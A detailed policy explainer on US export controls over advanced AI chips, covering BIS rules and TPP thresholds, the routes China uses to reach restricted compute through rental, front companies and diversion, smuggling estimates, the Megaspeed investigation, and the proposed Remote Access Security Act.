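# Closing compute-access loopholes: rules for cloud providers, data centres and transshipment countries

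## How US chip controls work and what they leave open

The US government uses export controls to decide who abroad may obtain the advanced chips that train and run large AI models. Data centres house thousands of these chips, and the processing power they supply is called compute. The government introduced the controls in October 2022, aiming them mainly at China. It has since tightened, loosened and rewritten them several times, most recently on 19 November 2026.

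The controls began as rules about goods shipped from a seller to a buyer. They fit chips badly because a chip's owner can rent it to someone on another continent. A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced Nvidia processor has often been able to rent one in Japan or Malaysia. It can also buy through a company that conceals its owner, or pay a middleman to forward servers from a country where the original sale was legal.

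### The agency, the statute and the regulations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the law firm Baker McKenzie describes as the main US statute for "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. ECRA allows BIS to keep a list of controlled items and require licences for moving them. BIS does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which companies worldwide must consult if they handle American technology. Congress also exempted BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft and hear comments before a rule takes effect, so chip rules can change from one day to the next. BIS invoked this exemption in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

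The EAR regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS defines an export in *§ 734.13 Export* chiefly as a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Goods that pass through other countries on the way count as exports to their final destination, so a server shipped from California to Shenzhen through Kuala Lumpur is an export to China. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer, under *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, is a change in an item's end use or end user within a single foreign country. A data centre therefore makes a transfer if it sells its servers to the company next door, or if it leaves them in their racks but puts them to a different use.

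The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in its *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* that an American-made item stays under the Export Administration Regulations however many times its owners resell it. If an American company sells servers to a Taiwanese company, which resells them to a Malaysian one, the Malaysian company still needs permission to send them to China. If it sends them without permission, BIS can fine it or cut it off from US exports.

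Most items subject to the EAR can be shipped without a licence. Whether an item needs one depends on how BIS classifies it, where it is going, who will have it and what they will do with it.

### How a chip comes under control

BIS gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers and electronic assemblies that contain them fall under 4A090. A server holding eight of these chips therefore faces much the same restrictions as a single chip.

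What puts a chip into 3A090 is mostly arithmetic speed. The first version of the test, in 2022, combined speed with the bandwidth of the links between chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as the products they replaced but had slower links. Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year those chips stayed legal, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis that the China-focused newsletter published in spring 2026. BIS rewrote the test in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since then the central measure has been total processing performance, or TPP:

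TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula multiplies this rate by 2 because engineers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Manufacturers normally count them separately in their data sheets too, so in practice one can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The formula ignores the doubled speed that manufacturers often advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

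Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast but each operation counts double, so the TPP is the same. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 36,000.

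PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists the TPP thresholds in 3A090 as 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600. A TPP of 4,800 is enough on its own to make a chip controlled, and the H100 scores more than three times that. The two lower thresholds are combined with "performance density", TPP divided by chip area, to catch small but efficient processors. Nvidia designed its H20 for the Chinese market with these thresholds in mind. ChinaTalk counts an H20 as about 15% of an H100, which implies a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. Chinese buyers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for them too in April 2025.

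Speed also affects how BIS treats a licence application. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to many conditions. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the B200 is too fast.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but most are made abroad by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The United States claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which subjects a foreign-made item to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design software, so in practice the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip, including those that never enter the United States. The version for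 advanced computing applies to items bound for "any location worldwide", a phrase from BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025. BIS never enforced that rule and rescinded most of it in November 2026, but it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Whose company it is, and what the seller knows

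If the licence requirement depended only on where chips were delivered, a Chinese company could avoid it by having them sent to a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS therefore applies a headquarters test. Country Group D:5 in the EAR lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A licence is required to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the chips will be located. BIS restated this as existing law in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

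The test leads to some odd results. Under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese company could apply to import H200s into China and get a case-by-case review. If it wanted the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS would presume denial. Renting H200s from a Malaysian company required no such review at the time.

The headquarters test depends on how good the seller's information about its customer is. Corporate ownership can run through several countries and a series of nominees, and many of the EAR's restrictions on end users and end uses bind a seller only if it has "knowledge" of the relevant facts. BIS defines that word broadly in *Part 772* of the EAR, to include both positive knowledge and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. A court or an enforcement officer can infer such awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately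 avoided finding out.

Suppose a server distributor receives an order for several hundred machines from a four-month-old company that has no data centre and wants delivery to a freight warehouse. Even if nobody has told the distributor that the machines are going to China, it may have knowledge in the legal sense, and deliberately not asking does not improve its position. But knowledge requires awareness of at least a high probability, so a seller who asks sensible questions and receives well-forged answers may not have it. A restriction that depends on knowledge would then not bind that seller. A licence requirement for a whole country avoids this problem because it applies to every shipment there except those that BIS has specifically exempted, but it means that sales to honest buyers in that country need licences too.

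### Three routes to restricted chips

The simplest way for a Chinese company to get around the controls is to rent computing power. A cloud company outside China buys and keeps the chips, and the Chinese customer runs software on them over the network. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and export lawyers call it remote access. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For years, therefore, the practice was lawful unless it involved companies on US blacklists or certain military uses. In 2025 BIS also warned that letting Chinese customers train AI models on advanced chips could require a licence if the work might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according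 to Baker McKenzie.

The biggest Chinese technology companies used this route openly. According to TechSpot, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and that this shift had sped up after Washington tightened controls in April 2025. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to a Japanese cloud provider's 15,000 B200 chips, equivalent to about 34,000 H100s by total processing performance (TPP). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, wrote in May that such arrangements were "not clandestine or illicit" under the law at the time. It also counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted US technology through clouds in other countries.

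Renting compute is still legal, but since 19 November 2026 anyone supplying chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China.

A company can also buy the chips while hiding that it is the buyer. It sets up or takes over a firm in a third country, keeps its own name out of the ownership records, and has that firm order the hardware as an ordinary local customer. This is unlawful without a licence even if the chips never reach China, because the headquarters test is based on the buyer's ultimate parent. An inspector walking through two data centres in the same Malaysian industrial park, with the same servers and the same Chinese user, would see no difference even if the user rented one from a truly independent Malaysian business and held the other through a nominee. The rental was generally lawful before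 November 2026, but the nominee's purchase of the chips was a violation from the start.

The remaining route is physical diversion, in which someone buys chips for delivery to a country where the sale is permitted, then sends them on to China without a licence. Transshipment, the movement of goods through an intermediate country, is an ordinary part of trade and often lawful. The law forbids diversion, which means sending a controlled item to an unauthorised user or place. The shipment was an unlicensed export to China if the plan existed when the goods left the United States, and an unlicensed reexport if a buyer abroad decided on it later. Both are smuggling in the ordinary sense, as is buying through a front company when the chips then cross into China.

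Reselling the chips inside China is not illegal, and dealers advertise them. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors online in July 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 stores offering restricted chips, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collects these reports along with indictments. Its cases range from a college student's six older A100 chips to servers worth $2.5 billion.

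### How many chips, and how much rented compute

Nobody has an official count of either smuggled chips or rented compute, at least not one that any government has published. The best public figures come from a few researchers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024 in a report of June 2025, CNAS (2025). ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both carried the estimate through to the end of 2025. For rented compute there is ChinaTalk's analysis again, and a separate attempt by King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

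Most of them count in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that converts different chips by their peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100e, slightly more than the ratio of the two TPP scores calculated above. The unit ignores memory, which matters a good deal when a model is answering users rather than being trained.

| Source | What it covers | Central estimate | Range |
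|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Smuggled, 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggled, through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled, through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Rented | 1.03 million H100e | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| King | Rented | About 670,000 H100e if press reports are accurate | 670,000 to 9 million |

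The ChinaTalk and Epoch AI ranges are 90% intervals from Monte Carlo simulations. The researcher gives each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, has a computer draw from those ranges many thousands of times, and looks at the spread of the results. The spread shows how much the estimate could vary under those assumptions, but it is only as reliable as the assumptions.

Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the most careful of the three, uses two methods. The first adds up all public allegations of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, which total almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI lowered this total for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adjusts for chips that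 bypass the dealers. This gave about 700,000. The published figure combines the two results, with more weight on the first.

Estimates of how many chips are diverted depend almost entirely on the share of smuggling that comes to light. The total is four times the documented count if investigators and journalists find one smuggled chip in four, and ten times if they find one in ten. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based on an analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud rather than on measurement. (The upper end of its range is 80% in the main text and 60% in a note.) Two cases, concerning the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for roughly nine-tenths of the documented total by Epoch AI's figures. Most of the allegations had not been proven in court when it published. A plea deal in the Hao Global case supports the belief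 that the chips reached China, but that case involved only 1,776 H100s.

Averaging the two estimates makes the range look somewhat narrower than the evidence supports. The separate estimates had lower limits of 180,000 and 230,000, but the combined estimate has a lower limit of 290,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging two skewed distributions narrows the interval and raises the median. Epoch AI is still almost certain that more than 300,000 H100e were smuggled, which is hard to reconcile with a 90% interval that starts below that number.

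The three smuggling estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is only limited evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based the resale part of its estimate on the CNAS method. A single news story can also change an estimate substantially, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. The estimates do support that smuggling was large and grew between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's median implies that smuggled chips account for about a third of all the compute in China.

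Rented compute is even harder to count, because renting diverts no chips and may be legal. ChinaTalk started from data centre projects that reporters or tender documents had linked to Chinese companies. The largest is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates for ByteDance. The simulation gave each project a range of possible sizes, then multiplied the total by a guessed factor to account for undiscovered arrangements. The median estimate of about a million H100e makes renting the largest source of compute in ChinaTalk's accounts, ahead of domestic chips (904,000), legal imports (460,000) and smuggling (452,000). ChinaTalk's companion piece, which estimated what Chinese AI companies would need to train and run their models, arrived at the same overall total of about 2.8 million. This agreement gives some support to the total, but little to the split between renting and the other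 sources.

King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025 and subtracted the chips that belong to companies without a cloud business, those sold to China, and those that American AI laboratories use themselves. After some further sorting, about 9 million remained. That is the total available for anyone to rent, so it is a ceiling on Chinese use and not an estimate of it. Her lower figure of 670,000 is the sum of what journalists have reported, and she thinks the truth is probably close to it if the reports are right. ChinaTalk's figure is fairly close to this one, but it also depends heavily on press reports. A large contract unknown to reporters would be missing from King's lower figure and would enter ChinaTalk's only through the guessed multiplier.

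Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were doing this in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubted that it would work, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the heavy traffic during training is between chips in the same building, so a delay between Johor and Beijing hardly affects it. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a more serious obstacle.

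ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. The providers could work out much of the answer from their billing records.

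## Megaspeed: a Singapore cloud company under investigation

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, where it rented computing power to Chinese customers. It is one of two cases that account for most of the chip smuggling Epoch AI has documented. No court has found that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and no criminal charges against it had been reported by 24 November 2026. The evidence that it served Chinese companies is much stronger than the evidence that it sent chips to China, but serving them was generally lawful at the time.

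### A Chinese gaming company's overseas arm

Megaspeed started as the overseas business of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company whose owners include China's central government and several local governments. 7Road split off its Singapore operation in 2023 and renamed it Megaspeed. Much of what the public knows about the company comes from the New York Times investigation *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), for which reporters visited sites in four countries and examined shipment records and business registrations.

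The split changed Megaspeed's legal position. Under the headquarters test, selling advanced chips to a subsidiary of 7Road would have required a licence, but an independent Singaporean company could buy the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia without one. Nvidia's compliance team looked into Megaspeed and concluded that it was independent, "wholly owned and operated by a company based and headquartered outside China", with no Chinese shareholders.

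On paper, Megaspeed's Singaporean director owns it through a shell company. A reporter who went to the shell company's address found an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach the director. A human resources manager at Megaspeed's Singapore office said that most of the directors were based in China and rarely visited, and that most of the clients were Chinese. Alice Huang, Megaspeed's managing director for its first eight months and its chief executive in 2025, came from a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit networks through public records, concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

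None of this proves that Megaspeed has a Chinese parent. Someone living in Shanghai can own a company in Singapore, and a business that splits from its parent often keeps its old contacts. But the headquarters test also depends on where the company itself is headquartered, which may not be Singapore if most of its directors work in China. Knowing where Megaspeed's billions came from might help show whether it has a Chinese parent, but the New York Times could not establish their source. Even a large advance from a Chinese customer would not necessarily make that customer the owner.

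### Purchases through Malaysia

In early 2024 Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Between June 2024 and June 2025 Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion, according to trade records the New York Times obtained. One shipment, flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur in June 2024, held $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips. The importer's address on the shipping records was a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign over it.

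Aivres Systems, a California subsidiary of the large Chinese technology company Inspur, sold Megaspeed most of the restricted hardware. In 2023 the US government put Inspur on its Entity List for supporting the Chinese military. The list names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Aivres was not on it, and legal experts told the New York Times that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it was based in the United States. If Megaspeed, a former subsidiary of a Chinese company, really was independent, none of these sales needed a licence.

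Megaspeed put the chips in data centres in Indonesia and in Johor, the Malaysian state bordering Singapore. It leased Nvidia capacity to Alibaba at many of its Southeast Asian sites, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of a December 2025 Bloomberg investigation. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

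"On behalf of" could describe either lawful rental from an independent company or a purchase that would have needed a licence because the buyer was a front for Alibaba. No published report contains a contract that would show which it was.

### The 2024 inspection and the end of sales

The US Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity while monitoring chip sales and opened an investigation in 2024. That September a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. According to the New York Times, this worried officials because smugglers sometimes show hardware to an inspector and then ship it elsewhere. Officials suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China but had no conclusive evidence.

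After the visit, US officials passed their concerns to Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia, but the shipments continued. Speedmatrix had bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in the three months after June 2024, and it bought roughly another billion over the following nine, so about half of the recorded purchases came after an American inspector had seen the boxes. BIS could have blocked further sales by putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, but it did not do so until 2026. Because there was no listing and no licence requirement for Malaysia, Nvidia and its resellers had to decide whether what they knew about Megaspeed was reason enough to stop selling.

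Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, when it put the company on its "no sell" list. Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia the month before for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The public learned this more than a year later from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Also in June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that this inspection took place in Singapore. The chips that reporters had traced were in Malaysia and Indonesia, so the agents could question executives in Singapore but probably saw few of the machines.

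When the New York Times asked about Megaspeed in October 2025, Nvidia confirmed that the company had placed no orders for months, but did not explain why or mention the no-sell list. A spokesman said Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's facilities several times, most recently that week, and had "found no evidence of diversion". He described Megaspeed as "running a small commercial cloud", which US rules allowed. Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

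Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told the newspaper that Nvidia's executives should have questioned the sales because of Megaspeed's ownership claims and possible ties to blacklisted companies. Nvidia's officials had said that Megaspeed raised no red flags. This disagreement matters legally because the export regulations define "knowledge" broadly. But a seller that investigates and reaches the wrong conclusion has not necessarily broken the law.

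### More chips imported than Nvidia saw

Bloomberg's December 2025 investigation compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia had found at Megaspeed's sites. From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for AI. Those figures, as relayed by Crypto News Navigator, come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC carried the same summary and said a company called Big Trade Data had compiled the records.

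The two numbers imply a price of about $34,000 per GPU, which is plausible for chips sold inside complete servers. The total is more than double the New York Times figure, which covered only Speedmatrix's imports into Malaysia over about a year. More than half of the hardware came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If half of the GPUs were Blackwell chips as fast as the B200 and the rest matched the H100, Megaspeed's imports would amount to roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents.

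Megaspeed imported "tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when checking its data centers", according to Bloomberg's summary of its story, which the newsletter Ben's Bites reproduced. Neither that summary nor Epoch AI's account of the findings gives an exact count. A gap of 20,000 chips would be about 15% of the imports, and a gap of 90,000 would be two-thirds.

Diversion is only one possible explanation for a gap of either size. Epoch AI describes the shortfall as one in Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres, so some of the missing chips could have been in Indonesia. Others could have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed might also have resold some of them lawfully. And if it imported servers into Malaysia and later moved them to Indonesia, adding the two countries' customs records would count those servers twice. Megaspeed could presumably confirm or rule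 out most of these explanations from its own inventory, but it has not published one.

Nvidia's description of a small commercial cloud is hard to reconcile with 136,000 GPUs. The description may match what Nvidia's staff saw, in which case it supports Bloomberg's finding of a gap. Nvidia's statement that it found no evidence of diversion is only limited evidence that none occurred, because staff visiting a data centre can confirm that certain chips are there but learn little about where the others went.

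### The investigations become public

The case became a political matter in November 2026. Over the following two weeks, the Commerce and Justice Departments issued a joint statement about Megaspeed, and BIS introduced new restrictions on supplying data centres that serve Chinese companies.

In a joint statement dated 17 November, the departments confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. They promised to pursue "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", but announced no charges and did not say how many chips were involved or what they were worth, as the Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) pointed out in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* ("The Megaspeed case becomes a US criminal investigation"). The departments also said that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

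Accounts differ on how the case reached the Justice Department. According to the joint statement, Justice took the lead after the June 2025 inspection. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says that Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request. According to 黃, the New York Times reported that the handover came after Nvidia's general counsel approached the investigators and said that senior Commerce officials had agreed to the contact. Commerce officials replied that those senior officials had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia and had not interfered.

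Singapore's police told the New York Times in 2025 that they were conducting their own investigation into whether Megaspeed had broken local laws, but did not say which laws. That February, they had arrested nine people, including executives of other technology companies, over misleading claims about where servers with Nvidia chips would end up. The police have not said whether they suspect Megaspeed of making similar claims. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026 that investigations into Megaspeed were continuing.

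Megaspeed denied wrongdoing again that month. It said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The company also said Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and no longer held any position there.

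On 23 November BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The filing came hours after Jensen Huang's reinstatement, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The new entries include Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Thai and Indonesian companies, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Suppliers now need a licence to provide any of the seven with anything subject to US export regulations, and BIS will presume that it should refuse applications.

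The Entity List rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The rule contains no finding that diversion took place. A committee of officials from several departments assesses that risk without a hearing, whereas a criminal conviction would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal avenues to protect its rights.

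The listing also shows how hard it is to track such a group. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, but it is an Indonesian subsidiary, and Malaysia's trade ministry replied that no such company operated a data centre or rented space in one there, as Tan reported. Malaysia's investment agency planned to advise every Malaysian data centre operator not to host or serve the seven companies. The advice could affect Megaspeed sooner than the US listing, which stops new supplies but leaves existing chips in place. If the operators follow it, Megaspeed will have to move its chips in Malaysia, switch them off or sell them. Since 19 November, selling them to another company in Malaysia has generally required a US licence unless the buyer is American.

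### Telling rental from diversion

Prosecutors could have a case against Megaspeed on either of two grounds. If it sent restricted chips to China without a licence, that was illegal whoever owned the company. If its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, buying the chips without a licence was illegal, even if every chip stayed in Johor. If neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent was in China and it had bought the chips lawfully, it was generally allowed to rent their computing power to Alibaba until November 2026.

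Much of the evidence against Megaspeed is as consistent with lawful rental as with either offence. A cloud company that wanted to serve Chinese customers would hire people with Chinese contacts and buy far more chips than Southeast Asian demand could explain. It would also need few staff in Singapore, because the machines were elsewhere and customers connected remotely. The near-empty office and the Chinese client list look suspicious, but they do not show that any chips entered China.

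An inspector who visits a data centre faces a similar problem. Suppose a company has imported 1,000 servers. At its data centre in Johor, the inspector finds 600 running and 200 in boxes, and the manager says the other 200 are in Indonesia. The boxed servers may be waiting for a truck or for electrical work, which often runs late in new data centres. A month later, the inspector might find 200 servers at the Indonesian site, but would have to compare serial numbers to know that they aren't the ones that were boxed in Johor. Even a server that is present may be incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes cases in which smugglers removed the chips from servers after an inspection, and notes that individual chips are much harder to trace once inside complete systems.

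Investigators can also compare the electricity Megaspeed's chips would need with the power available at its sites. An H100 server with eight chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts and a comparable B200 server about 14, so the company's 136,000 GPUs would need roughly 170 to 240 megawatts, before cooling, if they all ran at once. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials had noticed that Megaspeed's imports were too large for its disclosed data centres. This is good evidence that not all of the chips were running at those sites, but it does not show whether the rest were in a warehouse in Johor or a data centre in China.

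Renting out GPUs leaves better records than diverting them, because a cloud company has contracts, invoices and logs of who used which machines. Regular payments from Alibaba for thousands of working GPUs would be good evidence that those GPUs had not gone to China. Faking such records for a large fleet is harder than staging a row of servers for a visitor. But an inspector on a site visit may have no right to see the records, and they would not account for chips that the company never put into service.

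Megaspeed's census could narrow the gap if the law firm matches the serial number of every GPU against Nvidia's sales records and publishes the result. The census would still show only where the chips were in late 2026, not where they had been since 2024. Congress is considering a different approach, the Chip Security Act, which would have chips' locations checked after sale.

The distinction between rental and diversion now matters less for future sales, because the November 2026 rule also restricts supplying chips for large-scale rental to Chinese companies. The rule does not apply to chips Megaspeed had already bought, so to convict the company over those, prosecutors would still have to show that chips went to China or that a Chinese company was behind the purchases.

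## The Remote Access Security Act: is renting a chip an export?

If Megaspeed really was an independent Singaporean company, it could rent Alibaba chips that it would have needed a licence to sell to it. This is because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives BIS power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items but does not mention remote access. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA), a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access too.

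### Why BIS decided that computing power was not an export

BIS set out its position in three advisory opinions, in which it explains how the rules apply to particular facts. In 2009 it concluded that a company supplying computing capacity "would not be the 'exporter'" of data that a customer produces with that capacity and then exports, according to *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Suppose an engineer in Brazil rents time on a computer in Ohio, designs a turbine blade and downloads the design. The design is the controlled technology that crosses the border, and the engineer, not the cloud company, exports it.

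A second opinion, in 2011, dealt with cloud companies' foreign employees. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS decided that a cloud company did not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data, because the company was not the exporter of that data. In 2014 BIS added that letting customers run software on a remote server does not export the software, provided they do not download it. Latham & Watkins credit this opinion with allowing online software businesses to grow quickly without having to treat each customer's use as a possible export.

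The opinions assumed that the sensitive thing was what the customer made or downloaded. This was reasonable in 2009, when computing capacity was an ordinary commercial service, but by 2022 the US government wanted to keep the capacity itself from China. A Chinese company that trains a language model on rented chips brings its own code and data and leaves with its own model, so under the 2009 reasoning BIS has almost nothing to license.

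BIS could withdraw the opinions without Congress, since they are interpretations and apply only to the facts put to the agency. But it would then have to explain why a customer in Beijing logging in to a chip in Johor counts as an export of the chip to Beijing. ECRA defines an export of goods as sending or taking them out of the United States, and a remote login doesn't move the chip.

### What BIS could already reach

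BIS had some power over services before November 2026. ECRA lets it restrict activities by "US persons", including American citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under US law, that support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or foreign military, security and intelligence services, whether or not any goods move. An American cloud company that knowingly trained a model for a Chinese military intelligence unit could therefore need a licence. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that Americans supporting some activities may also need permission from the Treasury Department, which runs US financial sanctions. A remote user's access to controlled technology, such as chip designs stored on the server, can also count as an export.

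In May 2025 BIS issued guidance applying its powers to the training of AI models meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, where the training is for companies headquartered in China or another Country Group D:5 country. Suppliers might need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign cloud company if they knew it would use them for such training. A cloud company that already had the chips might need one too, because using them for this purpose could count as an in-country transfer. US persons might also need a licence to help with the training.

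All of this depended on the model's purpose and on what the supplier or cloud company knew about it. ByteDance could train a general chatbot in Malaysia without obviously triggering the guidance, although the same model might later be useful to an intelligence agency. A Malaysian cloud company with no American staff was also outside the limits on US persons. Oracle, the American company that operates ByteDance's cluster in Johor, was more exposed, but only if it knew of a forbidden purpose.

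### Two versions of the bill

Both versions of RASA would amend ECRA to cover remote access, but they differ greatly in scope. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains the full House text, H.R. 2683. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the Senate text, S. 3519.

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
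|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Items covered | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on BIS's Commerce Control List |
| Services covered | Any access through a network connection, including the cloud | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
| Risk | The commerce secretary must determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | Gives examples of dangerous uses, such as offensive cyber operations and surveillance |

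The House definition has no list of countries, so BIS could require a licence for a French company to use an American computer if the secretary had made the finding of risk. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill dealt with users from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, including Hong Kong and Macau, which is close to what the Senate text covers.

The House requirement of a "serious risk" is a fairly weak limit, because the secretary only has to find that the use *could* pose such a risk. The text also leaves open whether each customer needs a separate finding or one finding could cover every use of a type of chip. The Senate text is more concrete about the dangers. Its examples, according to Latham & Watkins, are training AI models that could help someone obtain or use weapons of mass destruction, or that could carry out offensive cyber operations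 or surveillance that undermines human rights.

The House bill also counts access as "remote access" only if it is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent. Freshfields read this as requiring at least negligence about whether someone is accessing the item remotely. A cloud company that never asks who its customers are might therefore be liable, but one deceived by a careful forgery might not. BIS can already fine exporters for innocent mistakes, so in this respect the bill may be more lenient on remote access than existing law is on shipments. The bill would not lower the standard for criminal liability. Its penalties would apply both to customers who obtain access and to companies that provide it.

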